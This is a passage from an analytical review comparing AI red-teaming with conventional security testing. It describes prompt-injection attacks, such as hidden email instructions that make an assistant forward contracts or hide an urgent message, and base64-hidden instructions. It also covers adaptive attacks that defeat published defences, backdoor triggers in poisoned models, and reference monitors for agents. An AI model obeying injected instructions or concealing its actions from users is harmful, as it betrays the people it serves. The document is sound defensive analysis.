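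Bullwinkel and colleagues say the 100 pages successfully evaded the classifier, which is a slight overstatement. The classifier gave uncertain results for these pages and passed them to people. The researchers also picked the pages because they looked like possible adversarial examples, so the counts do not describe phishing in general.

A larger problem with using this study to support the whole-system argument is that the phishers attacked the models, though with simple methods. Blurring a logo takes no mathematics, but it is still an attack on an image classifier. The study is good evidence that researchers who test only sophisticated attacks will miss what criminals do, but much weaker evidence that criminals avoid the model.

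In a larger study with similar findings, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detection methods on about 451,000 phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and examined 6,000 failures by hand. They also found simple tricks, such as removing a logo or changing its colour. Other pages imitated legitimate logos or exploited the order of a detector's steps, for instance by leaving out the login form it looks for. When Ji and colleagues altered logos themselves, both visible edits and calculated pixel changes undermined logo-based detectors. Criminals may use simple tricks because those still work, and could turn to harder ones if the simple ones stopped working.

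### How many known flaws need a model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often an attacker needs the model, which case studies cannot establish. Ma, Rong and colleagues searched three public databases and collected 2,888 vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Five security researchers then judged by hand whether an attacker would have to go through an LLM to exploit each vulnerability.

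Only 41 of the 2,888 vulnerabilities, or 1.4%, met this test. Another 75 were in software connected with LLMs, but an attacker could exploit them without involving the model, for example by requesting a file from a folder that should have been off limits. The rest had nothing to do with LLMs. Ma and colleagues report a similar result for an earlier collection, in which 11 of 1,229 vulnerabilities needed a model.

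The 41 flaws were rare but serious, and the databases rate just over half of them as critical. In 20 cases, the surrounding software ran code or evaluated an expression that the model had generated. For example, an attacker could get an agent built with the Langroid framework to produce a malicious expression, and evaluating it could give the attacker control of the machine. These flaws require both a model and careless software, so they fit the whole-system argument well.

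The 1.4% figure covers only flaws recorded in vulnerability databases, so it doesn't measure the share of all AI failures that involve the model. These databases list flaws in particular versions of software, and usually nobody adds an entry when a chatbot writes a threatening letter or a jailbreak succeeds. The figure also depends heavily on the denominator, since the same 41 vulnerabilities make up 35% of the 116 connected with LLMs. Finally, it counts flaws rather than attacks, and criminals could ignore a thousand known flaws while using one prompt injection every day.

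In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that mention LLM-related software, all published by the code-hosting service GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. From those that affected packages used with LLMs, they took a random sample of 100 and labelled each with one or more types of risk. Supply-chain problems, such as vulnerable dependencies, applied to 44% of the sample. Excessive agency, where a model has more freedom or permissions than it should, applied to 20%, and prompt injection to 18%. More than a third of the advisories had several labels.

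Two differences from the study by Ma and colleagues push the number up. An advisory can get the prompt-injection label without meeting their stricter test, and the sample contains only software with some connection to LLMs. Both studies nevertheless conclude that many of the coding flaws are familiar. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness specific to LLM systems, and most advisories described established weaknesses, especially command or code injection.

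Research papers are no substitute for these counts, because they reflect what researchers choose to study, and a neglected layer may have more flaws than a popular one. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) criticizes research on agents for mostly treating the model as the main target and neglecting the software around it. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 85 papers, finds a fourteenfold difference between the attention researchers give to how agents take in information and the attention they give to how agents act.

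The available counts therefore support the modest conclusion that a team that ignores conventional flaws in AI products will miss most of the flaws already in public databases. Nobody has published a comparable count that also covers failures in what models write, or one that shows which flaws attackers use.

### What the argument leaves to model tests

A critic can accept this evidence and still object that it only shows the surrounding software needs testing. The FFmpeg flaw justifies adding a scan but not removing any tests of the model. In the operation with the Python functions, the model's weakness provided the initial access.

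Sinha and colleagues would agree. They want cyber red teams to learn new methods for testing models, including randomised tests and searches for rare failures. They also recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm, and chemists or virologists about whether a model could help with weapons. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise want testers to look for old and new kinds of weakness. The objection therefore applies to a cruder version of the argument, though a manager looking for savings might find that version attractive.

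Model tests can also help security testers choose their attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. Larger models can often read it, so an attacker may be able to hide instructions in it. A smaller model may not understand base64, in which case trying such attacks on it is probably a waste of time.

A harder version of the objection is that attackers' behaviour is a reason to test a model only as far as an attacker would use it. Microsoft's team was not emulating an intruder when it checked how a chatbot treats people in distress, or whether an image generator is biased about gender. Sinha and colleagues include social and psychological harms in their merged teams' work, but the premise that attackers take the easiest path cannot explain why those harms belong there. Including them needs a separate argument, such as that security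 teams are well organised and could take on the extra work.

The problem becomes practical when time is short. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to prioritize the vulnerabilities with the highest risk and likelihood of exploitation. A team that follows this advice on the email assistant might spend its whole week on ways to steal contracts and never read the replies to tenants. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest starting from the possible harm and working backwards, which avoids some of this problem. Starting from a stolen contract leads testers to the login page, the retrieval component and the mail tool, while starting from a threatening letter soon leads them to the model.

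### A model that goes into thousands of products

The whole-system argument fits a company that has a whole system to test. A developer that sells access to a model may have thousands of customers building different products, such as an email assistant or a program that summarises patient records, and it doesn't know what permissions each product will have. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download have even less control, and Sinha and colleagues accept that these developers cannot fix the model's vulnerabilities after release. Testing the model beforehand may be their only chance to reduce a weakness in every copy.

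Part of the reply is that a developer who sells access to a model does run a system, with servers, accounts and network connections. Weiss and colleagues found the token-length leak in OpenAI's interface for other companies' software as well as in ChatGPT. This reply does not apply to a model that people download and run themselves.

A more general reply is that software engineers already deal with components used in thousands of products. The programmers who maintain FFmpeg can't test every video application that uses it, but they can test the library on its own, and the companies that use it can test their applications. AI developers and their customers could divide the work this way too, and the whole-system argument doesn't rule this out. Developers could also build a few typical products, such as an assistant with access to a mailbox, and attack those. The results would be only a rough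 guide because applications built on the same model may be vulnerable to very different attacks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out.

Testing the model is also more efficient because many products use it. If a model readily follows instructions hidden in documents, the same weakness can appear in every product that lets it read documents. Finding the weakness once in the model takes less work than finding it separately in a thousand products, and a developer who reduces it helps all the customers at once.

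Some weaknesses recur in models from different developers. Sinha and colleagues mention a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data from a model. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues present this as a failure of coordination between companies that the security profession's procedures for sharing vulnerabilities might have prevented. It is also a good reason for every developer to run a common set of model tests before release.

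But flaws outside the model can also recur across products. The token-length leak affected services built on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, because vendors had made similar decisions about how to send replies. A flaw in a popular library similarly spreads to the products that use it. Efficiency is therefore a reason to test any widely shared component early, not just models.

The same weakness can also have very different consequences. A hidden instruction might make a homework tutor with no tools give a silly answer, but make the email assistant send a contract to a stranger. The developer can tell both customers how often the model follows such instructions, so they don't have to measure it again. Each customer still has to find out what the model can access in its own product.

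## How a security red team tests an AI system

A law firm that has installed the email assistant can hire a red team of security professionals to find out what an attacker could do with it. The team works in stages: it agrees on rules with the firm, chooses an attacker to emulate, studies and scans the target, decides which weaknesses look usable, exploits them, works out the possible damage and writes a report. Published lists divide the work differently but keep roughly the same order. Every stage changes in some way when the target includes an AI model.

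### Rules of engagement

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so a red team starts with written rules. According to Sinha and colleagues, these rules settle the scope, the threat model, the testers' legal protection and the timetable for disclosing findings. They also set red lines to prevent accidental losses. For the firm's ordinary software, the rules might allow attacks on the mail server at night, forbid deleting anything and name someone to call if a server goes down.

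The model often runs on another company's servers, and the law firm has no authority to let anyone attack them. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not protect good-faith security research. A tester who sends many hostile prompts may look like an abuser and lose the account, so the team needs the provider's consent or has to keep to tests the provider allows. It should also ask the provider not to update the model during the test, because results from one version may not hold for the next. Testing with a separate mailbox of invented contracts keeps clients' real documents out of the testers' logs.

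Feffer and colleagues recommend that testers decide beforehand what they are testing, which threat model and kind of vulnerability to consider, and what counts as success. Success is easy to define when the goal is to steal a contract, but when the goal is to elicit threatening or hateful replies, the host and the testers have to agree on a standard first. Sinha and colleagues add that testers who look for such content need limits on their exposure to it and support afterwards, which few penetration testers have needed.

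### Choosing an attacker

In *structured threat modelling*, testers write down an attacker's goals, resources and usual methods, then choose attacks that fit that description. Sinha and colleagues advise basing these profiles on intelligence about real attackers and on data from the system itself. For the law firm, the attacker might be a thief hired by a rival to get one client's contracts. He has no account at the firm, but he has a few weeks and every lawyer's email address.

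The profile helps the team divide its time by showing how much harm each attack would do and how likely someone is to carry it out successfully. Suppose a leak of the contracts would cost the firm £500,000 and has a 2% chance of happening through the assistant this year. The expected loss is £10,000. A malicious link in a summary might cost £20,000 to clean up and have a 30% chance of happening, for an expected loss of £6,000, so the team tests for the contract leak first. The ranking depends on these probabilities, and few firms have enough experience with AI systems to estimate them well.

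If the system uses a commercial model, the thief can buy access to the same model, try hidden instructions on it for weeks, and send the firm only the email that worked best. The firm's logs won't contain his failed attempts. His tests are imperfect because he doesn't know the assistant's system prompt or filters, but a red team that emulates him should also test its attacks this way first.

STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, gives threat modelling more structure. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of what controls what, look for control actions that would create a hazard, and ask how an attacker could cause those actions. For the email assistant, one unsafe control action is emailing a contract to a stranger. The analysts would then look for every way to cause it, which might include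 a hidden instruction, a stolen password or a false entry in the address book.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The target was a swarm of drones guarding a military base. A vision model recognised people, and an AI agent helped a single human operator supervise the swarm. The attacking team knew only part of the design and came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly.

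One successful attack created ambiguous signals to lure a drone away from its route and from the real intruders. Another attack, which disguised the intruders as friendly troops, failed because the defenders had planned to identify their own side with tags. Walsh and colleagues list 20 attacks, of which only two were clearly aimed at the language model. They conclude that the method steers red teams towards the whole system. That is plausible, but there was no comparison team that worked without the method. Some questions also needed a practical test rather than a wargame, such as whether printed patterns would hide a person from the vision model.

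### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Red teams describe an attacker's methods using ATT&CK, a catalogue from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE (2026) says the catalogue is based on real-world observations. A *tactic* is what the attacker wants at a given stage of the attack, such as initial access to a network. A *technique* is a way to get it, such as phishing, and a *sub-technique* is a narrower version, such as phishing with a malicious attachment. A *procedure* is what a particular attacker did. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks.

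A team that emulates a known criminal group can look up the group's techniques and use them in a realistic order. Afterwards, the defenders can check which of those techniques they noticed.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE created it because traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. Most of its tactics come from ATT&CK. Akto, a security vendor, names two that have no real equivalent there: AI model access (ways of reaching the model) and AI attack staging (preparing an attack on it).

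ATLAS is much smaller than ATT&CK and is changing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 and 42 for November. MITRE labels techniques by the evidence behind them, and "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. This is more careful than Akto's claim that every technique in ATLAS traces back to something that actually happened. A red team emulating ordinary criminals can use MITRE's labels to prioritize better-established techniques, though it may then miss a new attack that criminals are about to adopt.

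Defenders also use ATLAS to analyse incidents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which is part of MITRE, used it to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. The investigators matched attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, mapped the sequence of steps and looked for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on, because blocking one could stop several attacks.

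MITRE's compromise in the dispute over classification is to give AI its own catalogue in the security profession's format, so one test report can cite both that catalogue and ATT&CK. The boundary between the two is becoming less clear, since the October 2026 version of ATT&CK adds techniques that target or use AI. Both catalogues describe adversaries, so they offer little help when an AI system sends a tenant a threatening reply that nobody tried to provoke.

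### Reconnaissance and scanning

During reconnaissance, testers collect what an outsider could learn about the target. Job advertisements may reveal which software the firm runs, and error messages may reveal which versions. Testers also want to know which model the assistant uses, what tools it has and which documents it searches. They can ask the assistant, but its answers may include tools that do not exist or omit real ones, so testers have to check them against the configuration or the logs.

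A vulnerability scan works best with a *dependency inventory*, often called a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product. The list includes components that other components bring with them, so a developer who chooses 30 libraries might ship 300. Matching the inventory against a vulnerability database is a quick and reliable way to find published flaws, but it cannot find unpublished ones. A match may also be a false alarm, because the product may never use the faulty part of the library.

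An inventory for an AI system must also list the model and its exact version, the data used to adapt it, the system prompt and the tools. If a provider hosts the model, the inventory may contain only a product name, and the provider may be able to change the model behind that name without telling the firm.

### Looking for usable weaknesses

Vulnerability analysis starts with the scanner's list and adds weaknesses that aren't in a database. Many of these are in the settings, so testers do a configuration review, looking for default passwords, storage that anyone on the internet can open, and unencrypted services. An AI system's logs deserve special attention because they may contain every email the model has read.

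In a permission review, testers ask whose account each tool uses, what data it can reach and whether a person has to approve its actions. An assistant that only summarises messages does not need permission to send any. Testers also need to consider tools in combination. Reading the mailbox and fetching web pages may each look harmless, but an assistant that can do both could send a contract out of the firm, because a request for a web page can contain text. The review reliably shows what the assistant could do, whatever the model writes, but not how often the model would do it.

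*Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. For example, a PDF might list a picture's size as 5,000 bytes but contain only 20 bytes of it, and a parser that doesn't check the size would read past the end of the picture into other memory. A fuzzer makes such files by randomly altering valid ones. Many fuzzers keep the altered files that reach new parts of the code and alter those further. Fuzzing suits the assistant's attachment readers and network interfaces, where a crash or memory error clearly indicates a fault. Random text sent to the model mostly produces fluent replies and no crash, so testers learn little from fuzzing the model unless a person or another program judges the replies.

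Testers can, however, fuzz the software that acts on the model's output. When the model calls the email tool, its request should contain a recipient and a message in a set format. The testers can replace the model with a small program that makes broken or forbidden requests, such as one with no recipient or one with ten thousand. The test takes few resources, is repeatable, and shows whether the code accepts requests it should reject. It resembles assumed-breach testing, in which testers assume that the attacker already controls part of the system.

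Model files need their own checks. Some formats, including Python's pickle format, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file, so loading a downloaded model could give an attacker control of the computer before anyone types a prompt. Testers scan for such instructions or check that the developer uses a format that stores only data. They also verify the publisher's digital signature, if there is one, to confirm that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it. A valid signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model. If someone contaminated the training data so that the model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase, testers have no reliable way to find the phrase by inspecting the file.

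A similar question is who can change the assistant's other data. A staff handbook might be editable by only three people in the personnel department, but anyone who knows a mailbox's address can add to its contents by sending a message, so checking the origin of the data cannot make the text the assistant retrieves trustworthy.

### Exploitation, impact and the report

In the exploitation stage, testers check whether the weaknesses can be exploited. One success is often enough to show this in ordinary software, but a model may follow a hidden instruction once and ignore it the next nine times. Testers therefore repeat the attempt and record how often it works, along with the model's version and settings. Tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT help automate this. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that emulate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let testers change the model,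 which makes it easier to repeat an attack after an update.

The choice of tools limits what a team can find. CSET compares choosing tools to equipping a red team for a bank, where lockpicks are useful for testing the doors but would give away a tester posing as an employee. Conventional red teams have well-maintained collections such as Metasploit and Kali Linux, which cover many kinds of attack. Sinha and colleagues describe the open-source tools for AI red-teaming as mostly model-focused research code that nobody maintains regularly. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from an open security project, says that each tool it lists addresses only some of the threats.

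To assess the impact, testers continue the attack after it first succeeds. They check whether the password for one mailbox opens others, or which tools the model can misuse once they have fooled it. Sinha and colleagues point out that cyber red-teaming mainly concerns harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. An AI system can also harm people with no connection to the firm's network, such as tenants or patients, and a conventional impact rating may not account for that harm.

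Microsoft's testers record the whole chain in a standard scheme. The middle column below shows how Bullwinkel and colleagues apply it to their email assistant. The right-hand column applies it to an imagined version of the FFmpeg attack.

| Part of the scheme | Hidden instruction | Old video library |
|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises a user's emails | The same assistant, opening a video attachment |
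| Actor | Scammer | Outsider who can send an attachment |
| Technique | Prompt injection through content the model reads | Exploiting a flaw in the software that processes the file |
| Procedure | Send an email with concealed instructions to include a link | Send a malicious file and collect what the server returns |
| Weakness | The model has trouble distinguishing instructions from data | FFmpeg version with a known flaw |
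| Impact | A user who clicks the link may lose data or install malware | Access to internal resources |

The scheme does not require a hostile actor, so it can also record failures that ordinary users encounter by accident. It can cover harm to people outside the system too. In one operation, the testers got a model to take part in a scam and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could talk to a victim. They recorded the actor as a scammer, the weakness as insufficient safety training, and the impact as financial loss or identity theft for the victim.

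Bullwinkel and colleagues link techniques to ATT&CK or ATLAS where possible, but similar attacks can get different labels. They file the scam under "LLM Jailbreak" and the forbidden requests written on an image under "LLM Prompt Injection", although in both cases the user was trying to get past the model's safety training. A count of techniques across many reports would therefore depend partly on who labelled them. The catalogues also change. Both cases use the tactic "Defense Evasion", which ATT&CK has split into two tactics in its catalogue for company networks, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS has its own list of tactics, but a report that cites either catalogue should say which version it used.

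In the final report, the red team explains to the host how to reproduce each attack, how serious it is and what might reduce the risk. For an attack on a model, the report also needs to include the number of attempts and successes, because a developer who follows the steps once may see nothing happen and conclude that the problem has gone. At Microsoft, the red team identifies the risks and the product teams develop the mitigations.

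### How much of this appears in published work

Few published studies apply all these stages to an AI system. *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a 2025 review from the Software Engineering Institute, compares 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. It shares most of its authors with the paper by Sinha and colleagues. According to the review, the cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better, though none described exploiting an AI component. The AI papers left out pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis and exploitation of conventional software.

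Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary of the review, counts ten stages in cyber red-teaming and six in AI red-teaming, which fits the four missing stages. It also says that 93 of the 99 AI papers looked only at direct prompt attacks, while 5% covered the databases from which a model retrieves documents, 1% covered training data and none covered the infrastructure that hosts the model. Elsewhere it puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85%, without explaining how this fits with 93 out of 99. Adversa AI sells security for AI systems, so its more detailed figures need caution, but they are consistent with the review's main criticism. Walsh and colleagues, who work at the same institute, summarise that criticism as a narrow focus on the model and a lack of connection to real-world harm.

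The stages are missing partly because of who writes the papers. An academic who tests a public chatbot usually has no host organization to agree rules with and no permission to scan the provider's servers. The cybersecurity papers may leave out AI because the systems they cover had none. Commercial practice, much of it unpublished, could also be more thorough.

Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full stack, meaning the model together with the software and hosting around it. It warns that incomplete testing leaves blind spots. But a small law firm has a strong reason to buy the basic test, which costs an eighth as much and may not cover the mail server or the software that opens attachments.

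## Prompt injection and other weaknesses that cannot be patched

Suppose the law firm pays for the full assessment and the testers report two findings. They used a malicious video attachment to break into the hosting layer, and a hidden instruction in an email made the assistant forward a contract. The developer can fix the first flaw by updating FFmpeg, but no update reliably stops a model from following instructions it finds in an email. The second flaw is the hardest case for the view that AI systems are software like any other, because security testers normally expect developers to be able to patch the flaws they report.

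### SQL injection and its cure

Prompt injection resembles a fault that web developers have known about for nearly thirty years. Many websites keep their data in a database and request it in a language called SQL. The law firm's client portal might build each request by pasting whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT title FROM contracts WHERE client = 'Smith'`

A visitor who types `Smith` gets Smith's contracts. If the visitor instead types `x' OR '1'='1`, the apostrophe after the x closes the quotation early, and the rest of the text becomes part of the command. The database then looks for contracts where the client is x or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every client's contracts.

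*Parameterised queries* prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE client = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it handles the name, which it only compares with the entries in the client column. It therefore treats hostile text as a name and finds no match. This works for every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of, and a tester can confirm it by reading the code.

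David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that websites now rarely have SQL injection flaws. That looks optimistic, since MITRE ranked SQL injection third in its 2024 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. But a developer who finds such a flaw today knows how to remove it.

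### One stream of tokens

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security professionals to expect a similar fix. A database engine executes instructions and stores or compares data, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the recruiter's request and the hidden text reach the model in the same form.

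A developer can put markers around the CV and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers and the instruction are also tokens, so they make some outputs less likely without ruling any out. Training a model to prioritize the developer's instructions has the same limitation. Filters for known hostile phrases do worse, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

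Agents also need to follow some of the instructions they find. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a problem report on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent reads that the problem depends on another one and decides to summarise both. The user would probably welcome this, but the agent has changed its task because of text it read, which is also how prompt injection works. The two cases differ in who wrote the text and how much the task changed.

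Some attacks would remain possible even if an AI system perfectly separated instructions from data. If a scammer sends an invoice with a false account number, an agent that pays invoices could pay him without following any instruction from him.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a *confused deputy* problem, in which someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program with that permission to do it for them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to the directory that held the computer's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way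 to determine whose authority it was using.

Engineers can fix this by making users hand over their own permission along with the file name, so that the compiler can write only where the user could. The email assistant has a similar problem, because a stranger has no right to the firm's contracts but the assistant can read them. The same fix is harder to apply to the assistant, since the stranger's email and the lawyer's request both influence the same output. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using an LLM where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

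He says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection, and the argument from tokens doesn't support a stronger claim. People also receive instructions and information in the same stream of words, and a competent secretary ignores a stranger's letter that tells her to send him the files. A model might become as reliable as she is. Experiments can test whether any model has done so, and the results depend heavily on how hard the attackers try.

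### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the attack and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks that adapted in this way. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences.

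Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence. In their automated attacks, a program proposes candidate attacks, scores the results and uses the best candidates to produce the next batch. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. The table gives some of the results for prompt injection.

| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
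|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Marks off trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training (MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Filtering (four detectors) | A second model labels text as safe or unsafe | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden check (MELON) | Runs the model again on a harmless task and flags any tool call that occurs both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

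The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had achieved success rates as low as 1% against the prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of the tests, the human contestants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These rates do not predict how often a scammer would succeed against the law firm. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and, when testing detectors, let the attacks use a score showing how suspicious each attempt looked. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all and did not study how much effort it took. They also say detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. But the contestants succeeded with only limited feedback, and security engineers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works.

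Other teams have had similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its testers and UK colleagues developed attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one.

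### Public competitions and the models of 2026

Competitions bring in many more attackers than one research team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues) reports on a competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded. CAISI helped to analyse a later competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker uses a fake marketing email to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

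The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Even against Opus 4.5, they found a working attack for 13 of 37 scenarios. Each model's success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of ideas.

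Attacks also carried over from one model to another. Those that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, and they call for defences outside the model.

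The competition was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could respond to what the agent did might do better.

Models released in 2026 resist known attacks much better. TechFeed describes a newer benchmark that uses 1,130 stored attacks in 28 scenarios and was built with Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. According to results quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's own test of agents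 that use a web browser, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers.

The improvement is uneven. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, found that 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2%, but many of its runs stopped early because they reached a spending limit. Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface.

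Testing a model against stored attacks cannot show how well it would resist an attacker who adapts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But new attacks written by several AI agents working together still succeeded against current models, and more capable models were better attackers. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new way of training models to resist injection, claims success only against fixed attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack, but the attacking program never got enough feedback to improve, so the paper does not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

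The law firm's risk from a scammer who copies an old attack has therefore fallen a lot, at least if its assistant uses one of the better models. Nobody has shown the same for a patient attacker who practises on that model. Low success rates are also less of an obstacle to an attacker with many targets. An injection that works once in 500 attempts should get a scammer about one contract if he sends it to 500 firms.

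### Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol

Sinha and colleagues accept that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. They say this changes which disclosures and mitigations should come first, but they still want AI red-teaming to become part of cyber red-teaming. Security engineers already deal with some unpatchable faults, including one in processors and one in the system that directs internet traffic.

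Researchers published the Spectre vulnerability in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can detect these traces by timing reads of certain data, and so work out secrets such as passwords. Removing the prediction was impractical because it makes modern processors much faster. Manufacturers and software developers instead blocked particular versions of the attack, often making programs run slower, and researchers kept finding new ones. Browser makers went further and assumed that a malicious page might read all the memory of the process it ran in, so they put different websites in separate processes.

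The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. The protocol dates from 1989 and has no built-in check that these announcements are true. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread abroad and cut off much of the world from YouTube for about two hours. Engineers have since introduced signed records of which network may announce which addresses. Encryption also protects a bank's customers if their traffic passes through a hostile network.

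In both cases, engineers stopped relying on the faulty component and built protection around it. Nobody decided that processors or routing needed a profession separate from computer security, so an unpatchable flaw is a poor reason to put AI outside that profession.

Prompt injection differs more from Spectre and BGP's weaknesses in how well systems can be protected against it. Engineers can describe how a particular version of Spectre leaks data and check whether a change stops it, whereas a defence inside a model lowers the attack's success rate by an amount that depends on the attacker. Signed announcements are a known remedy for much of BGP's weakness, and the main obstacle is getting tens of thousands of networks to adopt them. Prompt injection can also require only ordinary language and can make an agent act, whereas exploiting Spectre takes expertise and yields only information.

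### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, applies the same approach to agents. An operating system checks a program's requests against rules that the program cannot change, so it does not need to detect whether the program is malicious. In a secure agent, the model could propose any action, and a *reference monitor* outside the model would check the action against a written policy and allow or refuse it. The *trusted computing base*, the parts that have to work correctly for the system to be secure, includes the monitor and the policy but not the model.

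The paper draws on five principles from computer security:

- **Least privilege:** a component has only the permissions its task requires.
- **Tamper resistance:** an attacker cannot alter the trusted computing base.
- **Complete mediation:** every request goes through the monitor, with no way round it.
- **Secure information flow:** the system controls where sensitive information goes after a component has read it.
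- **Human weak link:** the design allows for people who approve requests without understanding them or who set up the policy wrongly.

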